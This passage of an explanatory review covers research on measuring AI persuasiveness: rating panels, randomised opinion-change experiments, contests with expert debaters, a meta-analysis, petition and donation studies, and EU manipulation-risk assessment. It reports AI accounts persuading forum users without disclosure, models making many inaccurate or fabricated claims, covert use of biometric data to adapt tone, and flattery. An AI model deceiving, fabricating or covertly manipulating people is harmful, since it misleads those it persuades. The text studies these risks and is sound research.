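In about 80% of pairs the two comments tie, nearly always because neither earns a delta. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.175 + 0.40, or about 58%. The same success rate therefore puts the AI at the 98th or 99th percentile among users and at the 58th among comments. Both figures are correct, but the gap between the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test and the 98th on the live forum is no evidence that AI is more persuasive on the forum.

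OpenAI's method could show whether evaluators preferred one model's arguments to another's on the same posts, and the company could repeat it for each new model without misleading anyone. Evaluators saw only the post and the reply, so an account's history or an early place in the thread couldn't affect the rating. The Zurich experiment lacked these controls, but it showed that undisclosed AI accounts repeatedly got people who had publicly stated an opinion to say that a reply had changed it, which no panel of evaluators could show.

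Having OpenAI's evaluators rate the Zurich comments would link the two tests by showing whether the AI replies they preferred were the ones that won deltas. The answer would be rough, because only about 70 comments succeeded, and getting it would mean reusing data from people who never agreed to provide it.

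## Human experiments on AI persuasion and the choice of outcome

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which gave each of its models a "persuasiveness score". The score was the average change in participants' support for a claim, such as that emotional AI companions need regulation, after they read an argument of about 250 words for it. Participants gave their support from 1 to 7 before and after reading. Anthropic described its newer models as "rated" more persuasive, but its participants, unlike OpenAI's evaluators, never rated persuasiveness.

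The study's first author was Esin Durmus, who had earlier compared the two kinds of vote on debate.org. The arguments defended 56 claims on 28 topics, which Anthropic chose because few people had firm views on them. The study tested Claude models that are now long out of date. Newer models changed opinions more than older ones of the same class, and the best, Claude 3 Opus, did about as well as people writing for a bonus.

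As a control, some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their answers. This is a weak control for the other topics, because someone unsure about AI companions can more easily give the answer the researchers seem to want. Such answers affect the size of the scores more than the comparison between models.

The scores for individual arguments are much less reliable, because only three people read each one. If people's changes in opinion have a standard deviation of one point, an average of three has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Anyone who trains or tests a persuasiveness scorer on Anthropic's public data is therefore using outcomes, but very noisy ones.

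### Early AI messages and lay writers

In late 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025). Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. Some participants read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, while a more conventional control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. In two of the experiments, other participants read a message by a layperson, or an AI message that an earlier participant had picked from five. The table gives each group's increase in support relative to the control group's.

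| Policy | AI message | Layperson's message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.6 points | 3.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |

In the third experiment, on four other policies, AI messages raised support by 3.2 points.

The last column is evidence on whether people can recognise persuasive text. Across the two experiments, the picked messages beat the unpicked ones by 0.9 points, though the margin of error just included zero. If the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, always picking the best of five would have gained about 2.3 points. So people may have had some skill at choosing, but they were probably far from perfect.

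Readers also described the writer of the message they had read. They thought the writers of AI messages were better informed, more logical and less angry than the writers of human messages, although about 94% assumed that the writer was human. Yet the AI and human messages moved opinions by about the same amount. If Bai and colleagues had asked only how logical and well informed the writers seemed, the AI messages would have appeared more persuasive.

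### More persuasive and less accurate

The largest experiments so far are in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In total, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated how much they agreed with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the later ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

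A 200-word message from GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model raised it by 2.9 points more. About two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers also varied how the models tried to persuade. Models told to rely on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Models that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more, but their claims were also less often true. The March 2025 update of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

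The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. In these conversations, the models made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it didn't become more persuasive. A model made to produce many facts may just get more of them wrong. The errors are still a serious problem for anyone assessing manipulation, because a conversation full of them would count as a success if opinion change were the only measure.

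These experiments also provide the best evidence so far on training an AI system with real changes of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scorer on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change, then used it to select the reply with the highest predicted change from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.3 points from a base of 7.3, a clearer gain than Dalmiere and colleagues got from similar training. But the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points, so using outcomes instead of labels doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy that Wei and colleagues found with their simulated juror.

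### AI against advertisements and experts

An increase of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what other kinds of persuasion achieve. In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reported two experiments with 19,145 participants on two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some participants talked with a chatbot, some watched a campaign advertisement, and others saw something unrelated or nothing.

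On tuition, the chatbots increased the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement increased it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots increased support by 13.6 points. A technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier experiment, at 5.9 points. The advertisements lasted no more than a minute, whereas a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. The result is therefore a fair comparison of two things a campaign could use, but it can't show that the chatbots' arguments were better.

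In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. Telling the models to rely on information didn't make them more persuasive overall, and it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

Even the way researchers code opinions can change how chatbots rank. Participants answered on a five-point scale, but the main results count only whether they ended up on the chatbot's side. A move from "neither" to "agree" therefore counts as persuasion, but a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" doesn't. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 beat Grok 4 on the minimum wage when Chen and colleagues used the full scale, but lost when they used the yes-or-no measure.

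*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders: winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded rated their opinions from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation.

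| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at points in their old conversations. They narrowed the gap only a little.

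When the researchers made the AI's replies about as short and slow as a debater's, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Much of its advantage seems to have come from how much it could say in one conversation. Annotators comparing a single AI message with a human message of the same length would probably miss that advantage, so the usual precaution of matching lengths can hide part of what an experiment is meant to measure.

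Most of the change had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### What pooling does to the comparison

In December 2025, between the earlier experiments and the contest with experts, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel's *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. The pooled difference was 0.02 on Hedges' g, a measure that divides the difference between two averages by the spread of people's answers:

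g ≈ (AI average − human average) / standard deviation

(The full formula includes a small correction for sample size.) The 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09.

The seven studies supplied 12 comparisons, which used several different outcomes.

| What the researchers measured | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 4 |
| Support for a policy | 3 |
| Perceived message effectiveness | 2 |
| Agreement with a claim | 1 |
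| Intended behaviour | 1 |
| Compliance in a quiz | 1 |

Hölbling and colleagues used ratings only when a study had no measure closer to persuasion, such as intentions or compliance. They looked for differences by model, topic and type of conversation, but not by type of outcome. Comparing outcome types would not have separated ratings from opinion change anyway, because they classified both sets of ratings as attitudes.

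Dividing by the standard deviation puts these results on one scale, but they still measure different things. If people rate AI messages 0.3 standard deviations above human ones, and human messages change opinions by 0.3 standard deviations more than AI messages do, the average difference is zero. A reader could wrongly conclude that AI and humans are equally persuasive, even though they differed on both outcomes.

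However, the two sets of ratings are too few to explain the overall result. If all 12 comparisons had counted equally and both sets of ratings had favoured humans by a large 0.5, the other ten comparisons would have averaged only 0.12 in the AI's favour. The real weights differ, but including the ratings is unlikely to have masked an AI advantage as large as the one in the later experiments.

Standardising can make results hard to compare even when every study measures opinions. Suppose AI beats humans by 5 points, and opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. This gives a g of 0.2. If people's earlier and later opinions correlate at 0.8, their changes have a standard deviation of only about 16 points, and dividing the same 5 points by that gives a g of about 0.32. To make the results comparable, researchers would need to use the same standard deviation for every study.

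The models and tasks probably matter more. The search ended in May 2025, and seven of the comparisons used a single message, which in five cases came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Results also varied widely between studies, and about 76% of the variance reflected real differences between them. With a standard deviation of 25, the upper end of the pooled interval is about 2.3 points, well below the 4- to 8-point leads in the contest with experts. That contest tested newer models in long conversations, so its result doesn't contradict the older ones. When the researchers limited the AI's speed and the length of its messages, it did no better than the best humans, much like the early models that wrote short messages.

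The pooled result summarizes reasonably well how AI compared with people in those studies, but it is a poor guide to whether a current chatbot is more persuasive than a canvasser. A meta-analysis meant to answer that question should report ratings, opinions and actions separately, and add newer models as researchers test them.

### When ratings and opinions agree

Some experiments measured both how persuasive people found an AI and how much their opinions changed. The raters were usually the people the AI was trying to persuade, so the experiments tested perceived persuasiveness. Outside annotators' ratings might match opinion change more or less closely.

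Opinion change and ratings of persuasiveness gave similar results in DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, from February 2026. In the study, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people randomly assigned to read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The warning also lowered ratings of the AI's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, close to its effect on opinions (about 0.24 on the researchers' scale).

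Ratings of argument strength and effects on opinions also fell together when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down in the contest with experts. Its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, and ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how human it seemed rose, so treating a human-like style as a sign of persuasiveness would have led to the wrong conclusion that the slower AI was more persuasive.

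*Sensed but Not Told*, a November 2026 experiment by Wei, Qu and colleagues, found that the measures agreed in one comparison but not in another. Twenty-four people wore virtual reality headsets and each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupils, along with instructions to adapt its tone. The participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

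Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensing data. Across all four conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards its position when it had the data. Ratings fell sharply after participants learned about the sensing, but the researchers found no matching fall in opinion change. One participant said the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but that it hadn't changed their mind.

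The study had only 24 people, too few to show that disclosure left opinion change unaffected. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity might explain the lower ratings. The result is still a reason not to assess a warning label by ratings alone, because people who learn about a tactic may criticise the chatbot more without becoming much harder to persuade.

*The AI's Poker Face*, by Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (October 2026), reported a larger difference. In the study, 616 people either talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism or, as a control, recorded their own views. GPT-4o was told to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, or to take no side. On a scale from 0 to 10, it moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it argued for that view, but only 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for that one. Participants' ratings of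 its persuasiveness did not differ detectably between the groups.

The ratings also did not reflect a difference in how GPT-4o argued. According to an automated analysis, it addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued "not far enough", but only 25% when it argued "too far". Participants may have judged each conversation against what they expected from that side, which would make the ratings a poor way to compare opposite positions. Good arguments for one side may also be harder to find.

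Frantzi and colleagues also report that flattery and excessive agreement went with higher persuasiveness ratings but not with more opinion change. This finding is tentative because GPT-4o behaved this way in about nine out of ten conversations, which left few for comparison, and the margin of error on the opinion result was about half a point. The study also did not assign flattery at random.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated an "immoral" chatbot and a control chatbot about equally convincing, although the title reports a lasting change in values. The researchers conclude that the participants weren't aware of the influence. If so, asking people how convincing they found a chatbot could miss the kind of influence regulators worry about.

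### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of ratings comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (April 2026). In this study, AI models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, those from which people said they had learned more also raised support for the petition more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is between averages for randomly assigned groups, so individual differences in readiness to be persuaded can't easily explain it.

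The same ratings didn't predict the effect on petition signing, with a correlation of −0.15. Changes in support for the petition didn't predict signing either, with correlations of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

In the second experiment, the AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. People signed by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but raised signing the least (16.2 points). Instructions that let the AI combine several strategies raised it the most (23.7 points).

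The lack of a correlation is weak evidence on its own. With 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the second correlation came from only eight strategies. The result also fits poorly with O'Keefe's review of 317 studies, in which messages that had more effect on attitudes usually had more effect on behaviour too. A plausible explanation from the researchers is that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and raised signing mainly among those who did. For example, a supporter of the flats could sign a petition after a five-minute chat without changing their opinion.

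Larger differences may carry over more reliably. In the contest with experts, the AI changed opinions more, and it also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI had separate instructions for this task, so the result doesn't show that the conversations that changed opinions most would also have raised the most money. Neither increase was detectable when participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

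### Evidence for assessing manipulation risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. This covers strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, particularly when it targets large populations or people making important decisions. Under the code, developers can use several kinds of test, including benchmarks, simulations and studies with people, and should provide evidence that holds up outside the test. Developers can therefore partly choose what to measure, and regulators have to decide which conclusions the results support.

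| Claim about a model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It can change people's opinions | A randomised comparison with an unrelated conversation |
| It is more persuasive than existing methods | The same experiment with human persuaders or advertisements on the same issues |
| It can get people to act | Recorded signatures, donations or other actions |
| Its influence lasts | Another measurement weeks or months later |
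| It could influence a large population | The evidence above, with an estimate of how many people it would reach |
| Its influence is harmful or manipulative | Checks of its accuracy and tactics, as well as its effects |

The last row matters because persuasion can also be useful. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to be truthful and used it to correct mistakes. A regulator who saw only the size of the opinion change couldn't tell whether a correction or a lie had caused it.

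Asking persuadees whether a persuader was honest is not an adequate check. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Fact-checking is a better test, and researchers can automate some of it. In the study of 19 models, an AI fact-checker's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' scores.

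Experiments with people are also cheaper than they might seem. On the same assumptions as for the flats arguments, detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes about 1,760 people if researchers ask for opinions beforehand. At an assumed £4 per person, that costs about £7,000. This is a lot for a student project but very little for a company developing frontier models, so cost alone is a poor reason for such a company to rely on simulated persuadees when it makes a claim about people.

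Time is a better reason to use automated tests, because a company may produce many versions of a model in a few months and can't run a long follow-up on each. It could reasonably use an LLM judge or a simulated persuadee to decide which versions to test with people, as long as it also tests a few that scored low. If the low scorers are just as persuasive as the high scorers, the company will learn that its automated test doesn't work. Automated tests can also show directly whether a model agrees to write propaganda or invents facts, because these are behaviours of the model that can be checked without a persuadee.

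The number of factual claims a persuader makes can predict persuasive effect in one setting but not in another. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the contest with experts, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A developer could use such counts to compare similar conversations about policy. But Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's use of sources and numbers was not clearly associated with its effect on opinions. Information was also the worst strategy for getting petitions signed. Developers would therefore need to check again whether claim counts predict persuasion when the models, the task or the outcome changes.

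General capability is not a safe substitute either. Among the commercial models in the study of 19 models, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive, and the March 2025 update to GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than a similarly sized version from August 2024. A developer that repeated its persuasion tests only for much larger models would have missed that increase. Outsiders can also modify models whose weights are public. With the scorer trained on opinion changes, a small Llama model became at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, so a test of the original Llama model would have understated the risk.

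Proxies are hardest to defend when a developer uses them to show that a risk is low. A low score might mean that the model is unpersuasive, but the model might also have refused the task, the prompt might have been poor, or the judge might have valued the wrong things. Before relying on a low score, a developer should show that the same test gives high scores to models that were persuasive in experiments. Even then, the result would support a claim only about the kind of persuasion measured in those experiments. A test that predicts changes in opinion about the minimum wage, for instance, might not detect a model that is good at getting supporters to sign a petition.
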